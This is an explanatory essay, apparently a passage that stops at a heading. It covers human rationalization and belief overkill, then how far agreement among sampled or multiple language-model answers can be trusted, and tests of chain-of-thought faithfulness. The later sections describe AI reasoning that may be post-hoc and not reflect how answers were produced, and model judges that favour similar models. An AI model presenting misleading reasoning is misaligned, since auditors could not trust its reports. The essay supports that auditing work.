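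Later work has partly restored the case for dumbfounding. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that McHugh's group repeated the original interviews and again found dumbfounding, though perhaps less of it than early reports suggested. The paper also criticises how Royzman and colleagues decided who had a reason, because people readily endorse a reason they are offered even if it played no part in their judgment. McHugh estimates that half of the exclusions under the 2015 criteria were false, compared with fewer than one in ten under his group's preferred criteria. Under those preferred criteria, some people still condemned the siblings for no reason that the researchers could find.

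McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn to classify some acts as wrong through repetition, and that taboo acts are the ones whose wrongness nobody discusses. This would explain why people find it hard to give reasons for condemning these acts in particular. It does not imply that people lack reasons for moral judgments in general.

The dispute complicates the test of whether an arguer's confidence falls when an argument fails. Royzman's students kept their conclusion after dropping their arguments, as people with a fixed conclusion would, but they had an unspoken reason that nobody had refuted. Suppose that a listener thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a speaker's conclusion is fixed, and then refutes one of the speaker's arguments. A speaker with a fixed conclusion will certainly keep it. If an open-minded speaker would keep it 80 per cent of the time, because of other reasons,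 then the probability that the conclusion is fixed rises only to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 35 per cent.

If the speaker had said beforehand that the conclusion depended entirely on this one argument, an open-minded speaker might keep the conclusion only 20 per cent of the time, and the figure would be 68 per cent. It therefore helps to ask people for their main reason before attacking any of their reasons.

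### When every argument points the same way

*Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments* (Baron, 2009) quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1976 account of the American debate over banning nuclear weapons tests. People who favoured a ban believed that tests were a serious danger to health, that they would not lead to much better weapons and that they increased international tension. People who opposed a ban usually disagreed on all three points. But the effect of fallout on health has nothing to do with the military value of a new warhead, so there is no obvious reason why someone's opinion on one should predict their opinion on the other. Jervis called this pattern *belief overkill*. Once people lean towards a decision, they adjust their other beliefs until none counts against it.

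Some of this pattern would appear even if nobody adjusted their beliefs. Suppose opinion is evenly split on each of the three questions, each person's answers are unrelated to one another, and everyone takes the side favoured by at least two of their three answers. Four of the eight possible sets of answers then lead to support for a ban, and three of those four include the belief that tests are a danger to health. A supporter is therefore 75 per cent likely to hold that belief and an opponent only 25 per cent likely, because their beliefs determined which side they took. A difference between the two camps on every question is therefore no sign of overkill.

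Under these assumptions, supporters who concede a point should be common. Only one of the four sets of answers favours a ban on all three questions, so three supporters in four would hold one belief that counts against their own position. The pattern Jervis observed is suspicious because such people seemed to be rare. Baron offers himself as an example of someone with mixed views. He voted for the Democrats in 2000 and 2004, but agreed with the Republicans about free trade, school vouchers and limits on liability lawsuits.

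People's views can also line up because they express one underlying value. Baron notes that opposition to abortion and concern for the poor could both come from sympathy for the vulnerable, or that someone might oppose both abortion and welfare because they want people to take responsibility for their behaviour. A shared value can explain why moral and political positions go together, but it is a poor explanation for beliefs about facts. Whether the death penalty deters murder does not depend on whether murderers deserve it, yet people who think it is immoral also tend to think that it does not deter murder, and those who think murderers deserve it tend to think that it does.

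For factual beliefs, a better innocent explanation is that the person trusts the same sources on each question. Someone who learned about fallout, warheads and diplomacy from one group of scientists who opposed nuclear testing would agree with them on all three, and might be right to trust them. But the three beliefs share a source of error, so a listener should give them together about as much weight as the scientists' word. Hearing them from ten people who read the same pamphlet adds almost no evidence.

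Finally, the facts may all favour one side, but this can explain the agreement in only one of the two camps. If tests were dangerous, useless and provocative, the opponents of a ban were wrong on all three points, and something else must explain why all their mistakes favoured testing.

### Baron's invented candidates

Baron first looked for belief overkill in two large surveys of American voters. In 1972, people's views on abortion had almost no correlation with their party (−0.05) or with whether they thought the government should guarantee jobs (−0.03). By 2004 these correlations had risen to 0.19 and 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation. He suggests that voters who joined the Republicans because of abortion later adopted the party's economic views. The correlations could also have risen without belief overkill, if voters changed which commentators they trusted or moved to the party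 that already shared their views.

His experiment separated these possibilities better. Shortly after the 2004 election, 171 people compared 36 pairs of invented candidates. The candidates in each pair differed on one moral issue and one other issue, and each combined positions that American parties usually keep apart. For example, one candidate wanted a constitutional amendment defining marriage as between a man and a woman and also wanted higher taxes on high incomes, while the other opposed both. Participants said which candidate they preferred and which one they thought was better on each issue.

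Someone who agreed with one party on both issues should have said that one issue favoured one candidate and the second issue favoured the other. On average, participants gave this split answer on only a third of the pages. The other two-thirds may not all be overkill, since people may be indifferent to an issue or disagree with their party about it. But Baron also found that judgments of one issue depended on the issue that accompanied it. To make sure that people were not just repeating their last answer, he measured their opinion of the accompanying issue from the five other pages where it appeared. For each point on a five-point scale by which the moral issue favoured a candidate, participants' judgment of the other issue moved 0.09 points towards that candidate. The other issue's effect on judgments of the moral issue was only 0.01 points, barely distinguishable from zero.

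Participants occasionally counted a position as an advantage for one candidate after usually counting it as a disadvantage for others. Fewer than 6 per cent of judgments were reversals of this kind, but when participants strongly favoured a candidate, 83 per cent of the reversals helped that candidate. Underlying values cannot easily explain this, because they presumably did not change from one page to the next. Participants also had no trusted source to follow, because the candidates were invented. Haste may explain some of it, since people who answered quickly were more likely to give matching answers. But even after allowing for speed, those who reported the fewest conflicts showed the most overkill.

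Baron calls his results a strong case for a small effect. That seems right, and small effects are common in this field. Stafford calculates that several famous experiments on rationalization moved people's ratings by between 1 and 13 per cent of the scale. But small effects on many arguments can add up to a large one. Suppose ten considerations are all neutral, and someone who favours a conclusion treats each as if it had a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Together they seem to have a ratio of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, which raises the person's confidence from 50 to 86 per cent when it should have stayed at 50.

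### Rationalization and expertise

Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is not always a fault. If the Ice Cream Manufacturers' Advocacy Group announced a study showing that ice cream adds three years to people's lives, a sensible reader would assume that the study was flawed and look for the flaw. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) gives this example and uses the word *rationalization* more narrowly. A person rationalizes when something that is not good evidence, such as self-interest, makes them favour a conclusion and then also biases their search for reasons to support it, but is not mentioned in the reasons they give.

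In the main example, Dana buys a newspaper and receives a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She decides to keep it. She tells herself that the seller should be more careful, that he sold her wet newspapers last week, and that everyone else would keep the money. If she had seen someone else do the same, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two questions for diagnosing such cases. Would Dana have been just as confident without these reasons, perhaps with other ones? Would she have found these reasons good enough if she had not wanted the money? A "yes" to the first and a "no" to the second suggest rationalization, although neither answer proves it. A rationalizer sometimes happens to find an excellent argument, and even a strongly motivated person may give up when they can't find a plausible one.

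A listener can seldom answer these questions about one person, but an experiment can answer the second for a group. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a 2002 study by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner, in which participants judged college applicants who had either good test scores and mediocre school records or the reverse. Participants who scored high on a measure of racial prejudice rated black applicants lower than white ones. They also tended to say that whichever credential was weaker for a black applicant, test scores or school record, was the more important one. Either view about admissions is defensible, so nobody could have detected the prejudice by examining one participant's argument.

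Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that experts are probably no better than other people at resisting rationalizing, at least in ethics and philosophy. People care about the answers to moral questions and seldom encounter evidence that proves them wrong. In a long argument, their preferences can also influence many judgments, such as which objections seem serious and which authorities deserve trust. Intelligence helps people notice bad arguments, but it also helps them find arguments for what they already want to believe. A 2013 review found that the tendency to favour one's own side is largely unrelated to intelligence.

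Their most direct evidence comes from experiments by Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman. Professional philosophers and other people judged a series of moral dilemmas and then accepted or rejected general moral principles. The order of the dilemmas, which should not matter, influenced the philosophers' judgments as much as the other participants'. The philosophers were also at least as likely as the others to then endorse principles that justified the judgments the order had led them to make.

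This supports the claim that expertise offers little protection against rationalization better than the stronger claim that expertise makes it worse. In another study, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other professors. If ethicists were especially prone to rationalize, their moral opinions should match their behaviour unusually closely, but they did not. The evidence also comes from few studies, several from Schwitzgebel's laboratory, and mostly concerns moral questions. Experts in fields such as engineering may differ, because a collapsed bridge can expose bad reasoning and philosophers get no such correction.

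A long list of arguments may mean less when it comes from an expert. Suppose an amateur has a 60 per cent chance of finding three respectable arguments for a conclusion if it is true, and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. Three arguments from the amateur then have a likelihood ratio of 3. If an expert who wants to defend the conclusion has a 99 per cent chance of finding three when it is true and a 90 per cent chance when it is false, the ratio is only 1.1. The expert's knowledge is still valuable, but listeners learn more from it by asking which objections the expert finds hardest to answer.

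Examining one's own motives does not help much. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite research showing that most people think they are less biased than others. Someone who looks for bias in their own reasoning and finds none may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Invented reasons for sound conclusions

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, defends rationalization, which he defines slightly differently, as constructing the beliefs and desires that would have made a past action rational and then adopting them. He accepts that the resulting story is fiction but thinks it is often useful. People act partly from instinct, habit and social custom, which evolution, experience and culture have shaped, so an action can contain information that the person acting has never put into words.

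One of his examples comes from Fiji, where custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood. Most of the forbidden kinds contain toxins that are especially dangerous to babies, but most women follow the rule simply because it is the rule. A mother who explains her behaviour by deciding that the fish must be dangerous has invented a reason that played no part in what she did. The reason is still true, and she can draw further conclusions from it, such as that she shouldn't feed the fish to a sick relative.

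The argument depends on the instinct, habit or custom being a good guide. The Fijian rule also covers some closely related seafood that is harmless, so the mother will believe some false things. Thomas and Sarnecka, replying to Cushman, object that rationalization sometimes helps people act well by making their beliefs less accurate. Such a belief can be useful to the person who holds it and still mislead anyone who takes it as fact.

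Cushman's account gives a listener reason to take a conclusion seriously even when the reasons given for it are invented. Suppose that such a custom is four times as likely to exist if a fish is dangerous as if it is safe. A visitor who learns of the custom should multiply the odds of danger by four. If a mother then offers three explanations that she would have thought of for any forbidden fish, the visitor should still multiply only by four. Dana's conclusion doesn't deserve the same credit, because it came from wanting $20, and people want $20 whether or not it is right to keep it.

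### One-sided reasoners in a group

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011, in Cushman's summary, that reasoning is mainly an adaptation for changing other people's minds. That would help explain why people find arguments for their own side much more easily than arguments against it. A one-sided search need not be a defect if someone else is searching the other side. Two committed opponents may between them find more of the relevant arguments than two neutral people who each stop at the first plausible answer.

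Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that a community can benefit from passionate advocates of unpopular ideas, but they doubt that it can ignore philosophers' motives and rely on bad arguments being refuted. The quality of moral and philosophical arguments is hard to judge, so bad ones may survive. People's preferences are also not randomly distributed. If most members of a profession have similar incomes, backgrounds and politics, their biases will favour the same conclusions, and nobody will be looking hard for arguments on the other side.

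They also think that rationalization makes discussion less productive. When people give their real reasons, a critic can challenge both the conclusion and the grounds for it. People who rationalize respond to a refutation by finding more reasons, and their real reason is never discussed.

Mercier and Sperber's view therefore gives a listener reason to be optimistic about an argument between able people on both sides, but not about one person with many reasons. In the model with twenty arguments, a listener learned almost nothing from a determined advocate's three best arguments, but a great deal from hearing everything that could be said for each side. Ten more advocates for the same conclusion would mainly help the first one search for arguments that support it.

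The most informative members of a group may be those who changed sides reluctantly. Schwitzgebel and Ellis mention the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries should give most of their wealth to charity. They suspect that few of the philosophers Singer convinced wanted to be, since most would have preferred to keep spending money on phones and restaurant meals. Wanting to keep one's money cannot explain why someone accepts this conclusion, but wanting to seem unusually moral might, particularly if they do not give the money away.

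## Agreement among repeated samples and among AI models

A person rarely gives more than a few arguments for a conclusion, but a language model can write a hundred chains of thought for one question in minutes. Developers often use agreement among these chains to choose an answer and decide how much to trust it.

### Letting a model vote with itself

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this method, which they called *self-consistency*. It has three steps:

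1. Give the model the question, along with a few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning.
2. Sample many chains of thought, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Ignore the reasoning and return the answer that the largest number of chains reached.

The rationale for taking the most common answer among several sampled chains of reasoning resembles Whewell's consilience. A hard problem usually has several valid solutions, which all lead to the right answer, while faulty chains go wrong in different ways and are less likely to reach the same answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM model got 56.5 per cent right with a single chain, written by choosing the most probable token at each step, and 74.4 per cent with the most common answer among 40 sampled chains.

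Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the chains the model rated more probable. This scored 74.1 per cent, no better than a plain vote, because the model gave correct and incorrect chains similar probabilities.

### When a majority vote helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority of three samples is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

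p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and its samples are independent, the majority of three samples is right 65 per cent of the time when p = 0.6. The majority of 41 is right about 90 per cent of the time, and with more samples the figure approaches 100 per cent. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785. But when p = 0.4, the majority of three is right only 35 per cent of the time, and the majority of 41 about 10 per cent. On a question that the model usually gets wrong, taking more samples therefore makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

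When a question has many possible answers, a vote among repeated samples can pick the right one if it is more common than any single wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30 per cent of the time. A vote will still pick the right answer if the wrong ones are scattered. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, that answer will get more votes than the right one about three times in four with 40 samples, and 99 times in 100 with 400.

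### What forty samples are worth

In one sense, a model's samples are independent, because once the question is fixed, nothing in one sample affects the next. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) confirmed this for rough numerical estimates. When one sample was above the model's average for a question, another was no more likely to be above it.

Multiplying likelihood ratios requires conditional independence, which samples from one model lack. Whatever makes a question easy or misleading for the model affects all its samples, so across many questions they tend to be right or wrong together.

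Let c be the correlation between two samples, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a single vote has variance v, the average of n votes has a variance of

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)c).

The average of m independent votes would have a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

With c = 0.3, 40 samples count as about three independent votes (40 / 12.7). The effective number cannot exceed 1 / c, so even a thousand samples would count as only 3.3.

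This figure can still be too high. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and its samples are right 90 per cent of the time on seven questions in ten, but only 40 per cent of the time on the other three. A single sample is then right 75 per cent of the time, and c is 0.28, so 41 samples count as about 3.4 independent votes. Three independent votes, each 75 per cent accurate, would give the right answer 84 per cent of the time. But a vote among the 41 samples gets almost all of the first group right and only a tenth of the second, or about 73 per cent overall, which is worse than a single sample. The formula measures how much random variation a vote removes, and on the second group that variation sometimes produced the right answer.

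In the same example, a user who sees 90 out of 100 samples give the same answer can be almost sure it is right, because the hard questions would hardly ever produce so much agreement. But if 90 per cent of the samples on the hard questions gave the same wrong answer, the user would see the same agreement on both kinds of question and could be only 70 per cent confident, even after another thousand samples.

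### How often models agree with themselves and are wrong

The value of agreement therefore depends on how often a model repeats the same wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from three OpenAI models in the GPT-4.1 family. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course had collected the answers, with 50 samples for each question. Agreement predicted whether the most common answer was right, but only weakly, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.59.

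GPT-4.1, the largest model, gave the most consistent answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least 80 per cent of its samples gave the same answer in 77 per cent of cases, and 48 per cent of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, and 36 per cent of those answers were wrong. These models date from 2025 and error rates will differ for newer ones, but the comparison shows that one model can be more consistent than another without being more accurate.

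### The same model with reasoning on and off

Newer models write long chains of thought before answering. If those chains are separate routes to the answer, voting among them should be especially informative. This is hard to test by comparing reasoning models with others, since they also differ in size and training. To avoid this problem, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) used Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which let users switch reasoning on or off. The study compared the two modes in a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and in one with 32 billion. It also included four other models for comparison. Each model, in each mode tested, answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

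The main measure was the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, this is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For example, if six samples are wrong, and four of them say 12 while two say 15, C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47. The lower C is, the less likely the wrong answers are to outvote the right one. Althoubi found these averages:

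| Problems | 8 billion, reasoning off | 8 billion, reasoning on | 32 billion, reasoning off | 32 billion, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

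Reasoning made wrong answers coincide more often in all ten comparisons, though four of the differences are small enough to be due to chance on their own, and the ten comparisons are not fully independent. A model also makes fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the two modes fail on different problems, which could explain the difference. When Althoubi kept only the problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers, wrong answers still coincided more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

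On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of one corrected about a quarter of the mistakes, both for models with reasoning on and for the others. Accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models, compared with 3.5 for the others, because the reasoning models had fewer mistakes to correct.

Althoubi attributes this to two opposite effects of reasoning. It makes wrong answers coincide, but it also reduces the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples are right, which are the problems where voting is most likely to do harm. In the Qwen3 models, that share fell from 37 to 14 per cent on average. Althoubi cites a study by Utkarsh Bahuguna in which voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 per cent of GPQA Diamond questions for one small model and 66 per cent for another.

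Voting can still pick the right answer when only a minority of samples are right, as long as the wrong samples are spread across different answers. It did so on 9.8 per cent of such problems for the reasoning models and 14.4 per cent for the others. We would expect a lower rate for the reasoning models if reasoning makes wrong samples more likely to agree, but the difference could be due to chance.

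An obvious remedy is to give more weight to samples in which the model seems more confident. Althoubi tested seven ways of doing this on eight models and five sets of problems, for a total of 280 tests. Six of the methods each used one signal from the model's own output, such as the probability of the final answer or the length of the reasoning, and the seventh combined all six signals. After Althoubi corrected for the number of tests, none showed a significant improvement over a plain majority vote. Before that correction, five looked significant, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5 per cent of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3 per cent of cases.

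The relationship between a model's confidence and its accuracy can reverse. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability for the final answer was a sign that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when reasoning was on. Althoubi suggests that the chain of thought has already settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so the probability reflects how strongly the chain points to that answer. The reversal did not appear in the larger model.

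The study used only eight samples per problem and models far smaller than the leading ones. It also tested only weighted voting, so discarding the least confident samples before the vote might still help.

### Does more sampling make reasoning more faithful?

The *faithfulness* of a chain of thought is the degree to which it reflects what produced the answer. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, asked whether it improves when a model draws more samples. Four models solved 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 samples each. Mehta also asked each model for the answer alone, without reasoning. If this matched the answer at the end of a chain, the chain counted as unfaithful, because the model seemed not to have needed it. (The next section discusses tests of this kind.)

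| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Faithfulness with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model and suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 "overthinks" when it has to produce several chains. But the faithfulness score is an average over samples, and the model writes each one without seeing the others. Drawing five samples instead of one should make the average more precise, not raise it from 0.27 to 0.89.

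A fault in the measurement is more likely. Accuracy on 100 problems must be a whole percentage, so a figure of 74.3 per cent suggests that some results were missing. With one sample, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also got only 78 per cent right, a score that a version of GPT-3 had reached by voting in 2022. Perhaps the program that extracted the answers missed some. Under Mehta's rule, a missed answer would count as different from the answer it was compared with, which would make the reasoning look faithful.

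Voting selects the chains of reasoning that reached the winning answer, but it cannot change how the model reasoned in any one sample. It would be more useful to know whether those chains are more faithful than the rest.

### Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons

Self-consistency discards the reasoning before it counts the answers. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose to measure agreement on each separately. For answers, if a share p of the samples gives each of k different answers, the measure is

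1 − H / ln k, where H = −Σ p ln p.

The score for agreement on answers is 0 when the samples are evenly split and 1 when they all agree. To measure agreement on reasons, Shukla and colleagues take only the reasoning chains that reached the most common answer, break them into individual claims, and score how different each pair of chains is, from 0 to 1. The score for agreement on reasons is 1 minus the average difference.

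Suppose twelve chains all give the same answer, but six rely on one set of claims and six on an incompatible set. Agreement on the answer is 1. Of the 66 pairs of chains, 36 are incompatible. If each incompatible pair has a difference of 1 and every other pair has a difference of 0, agreement on reasons is 1 − 36/66, or about 0.45.

The full score has two more parts, which check whether each step is valid and whether the answer depends on the steps. The four parts are combined so that the others cannot offset a very low value for one. Shukla and colleagues want to detect chains like one that calculates the profit on an item bought for $40 and sold for $55. It says that 55 − 40 = 10, adds an unexplained "adjustment" of $5, and gives the right answer, $15.

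The design has been published, but no results have. One of the planned tests is whether checking for agreement on reasons detects rationalization that checking for agreement on answers misses.

The proposal also conflicts with the original case for self-consistency, because Wang and colleagues saw different routes to one answer as a good sign, while different routes lower the score for agreement on reasons. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that two distinct proofs can both be right. The score would be more useful if it penalised only reasons that contradict each other. A chain that uses algebra and one that lists every case can both be correct. If one chain says that a shop sold 24 items in May and another says 34, at least one of them contains an error, even if both end with the same total.

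The total may still be right, because two mistakes can cancel out or the disputed step may not matter. But the contradiction shows that the model can reach this answer from a false claim, so a user should not count the two chains as two derivations. This resembles the case of the thirty experts who judged a painting for incompatible reasons. If the model has a good record on such questions, its answer is still evidence, but its explanations add little.

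The closest measurements so far concern contradictory verdicts, not contradictory reasons for one verdict. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave 15 models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and anyone can tell this without knowing which is true. A model that accepts only the false claim makes the same error without contradicting itself. When two models both accepted a false claim, they had both also accepted its opposite in 30 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the test. In the remaining cases, a check for contradictions could not prove that both were wrong. Consistency is therefore much weaker evidence that a model is right than contradiction is that it is wrong.

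More consistent models can even make more mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something and then judge it. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer the new question. The more consistent models also repeated more medical mistakes from a set that physicians had confirmed, even after controlling for the models' scores on standard tests. Ten models are too few to say why, but the result is a reason not to assume that a consistent model is accurate.

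### Do different models make different mistakes?

An archaeologist who doubts a surveyor does better to hire another surveyor than to ask the same one again. Similarly, a user can ask models from several companies the same question, which helps to the extent that the models make different errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected from random choice.

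Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they choose wrong options at random, both are right on 64 per cent of questions and they agree on a wrong answer on 1.3 per cent, so an answer they agree on is 98 per cent likely to be right. Now suppose their accuracy is the same, but both are wrong on 10 per cent of questions, instead of the 4 per cent expected from independent errors, and they choose the same wrong option in 60 per cent of those cases. Both are then right on 70 per cent of questions and they agree on a wrong answer on 6 per cent. An agreed answer is now 92 per cent likely to be right, so the chance that it is wrong has risen from 2 to 8 per cent.

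Kim and colleagues found that models' errors overlapped more when the models came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since accurate models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested this explanation on its own data, where the average errors of different models were strongly correlated, and found that mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause.

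Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. They measured similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

because two accurate models will often agree simply by both being right. Their version also takes account of the probability that each model gives to every option.

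Such similarity affects the common practice of using one model to mark another's answers, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will accept the mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers, and every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's models judged 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller model in its own family to be correct, and 67 per cent of those from a Meta model, although the Meta model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

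### What a panel of models is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for effective votes to nine models from seven companies. They had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time. The best single model scored 71.8, and Kohli estimates that nine independent models of the same quality would have reached about 94. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, so unanimity was informative, but much less so than the 99.99 per cent one would expect from independent votes.

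The right answers in this test were the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But Kohli found that item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only about 7 per cent of the shortfall.

A majority can also outvote a better model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting did not always select it.

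The average correlation between pairs of models does not determine how well a panel will do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that it cannot even determine how often all the models are wrong together. Suppose three models answer four yes-or-no questions, and their errors follow one of these two patterns:

| Question | Models that are wrong in the first pattern | Models that are wrong in the second pattern |
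|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | None |

In both patterns, each model is wrong on half of the questions, and both models in any pair are wrong on a quarter, the rate expected if their errors were independent. But the majority is right on three questions in the first pattern and only one in the second.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the leading models of mid-2026. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent), so no method that picks one of the models' answers could have scored above 94.8 per cent. Estimating the rate of shared failure from the correlations between pairs of models gave only 2.1 per cent. Chen concludes that combining models rarely beats the best single one, and that the gains come from adding models that fail on different questions.

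Choosing models from different companies is an unreliable way to find such differences. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ on false claims, and a correlation r between their errors, Gorbett and colleagues give the probability that both accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In one set of tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. If each model misjudges 20 per cent of false claims, this reduces the share that both misjudge only from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. If the model from the other family misjudges 25 per cent, the share is 9.5 per cent. The measured share fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with that method and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. Someone who wants a second model as a check should therefore try both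 on questions with known answers and count how often they make the same mistake.

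## Checking whether an AI model's written reasoning produced its answer

A vote among sampled answers doesn't use the reasoning behind them, but people who audit an AI system usually want to read that reasoning. A chain of thought may record how the model reached its answer, or it may only give reasons for an answer the model would have given anyway. The text alone seldom shows which, so researchers change something in the reasoning or the question and see what happens to the answer.

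Deleting a step from a model's written reasoning often leaves its answer unchanged. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a model diagnosing a 61-year-old man two weeks after a heart procedure. He has mottled skin on his feet, damaged kidneys and too many of one kind of white blood cell. In eleven steps, the model concludes that cholesterol crystals have blocked his small blood vessels. When Basu and Chakraborty deleted single steps from the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, on 486 medical questions, the answer changed less than 2 per cent of the time.

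The diagnosis may be so well supported that a doctor who forgot the blood count could still reach it from the skin, the kidneys and the timing. Or the model may have settled on it before writing the first step. Both explanations are also possible when a hundred samples reach the same answer through different reasoning. Asking the model to explain its answer does not help much, because the explanation is also text that may not show how the model reached the answer.

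### Taking the reasoning away

An auditor can delete the reasoning or cut it short, then count how often the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), one of the first such studies, and found that larger models' answers depended less on their written reasoning. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports the opposite. Young's 2026 comparison of twelve models, cited by Basu and Chakraborty, found that training method predicted faithfulness better than size did.

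Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models from Google and Alibaba on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a statement contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether someone's behaviour was acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. For each model and task, they replaced the reasoning behind 50 correct answers with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20 per cent of the answers changed.

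The result can depend on the method used to remove the reasoning. On the logic questions, Google's Gemma 2 9B was right 89.6 per cent of the time with reasoning and 65.4 per cent when told to answer directly. So at least 27 per cent of the answers it got right with reasoning were wrong without it (24.2 / 89.6). But replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20 per cent of those correct answers. With only 50 answers, the difference may be chance, but the two methods also used different prompts.

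A large change can also mislead, because disrupting a model's usual routine may stop it from answering at all. Basu and Chakraborty report that Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 correctly classified 79 per cent of film reviews as positive or negative with reasoning, but only 3 per cent without. They conclude that the model cannot function without its steps. But guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, so the 3 per cent suggests that the model mostly gave no usable answer. Rewording the request did not help, which rules out some formatting problems but does not explain why the score was so far below chance.

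### Steps that make no difference

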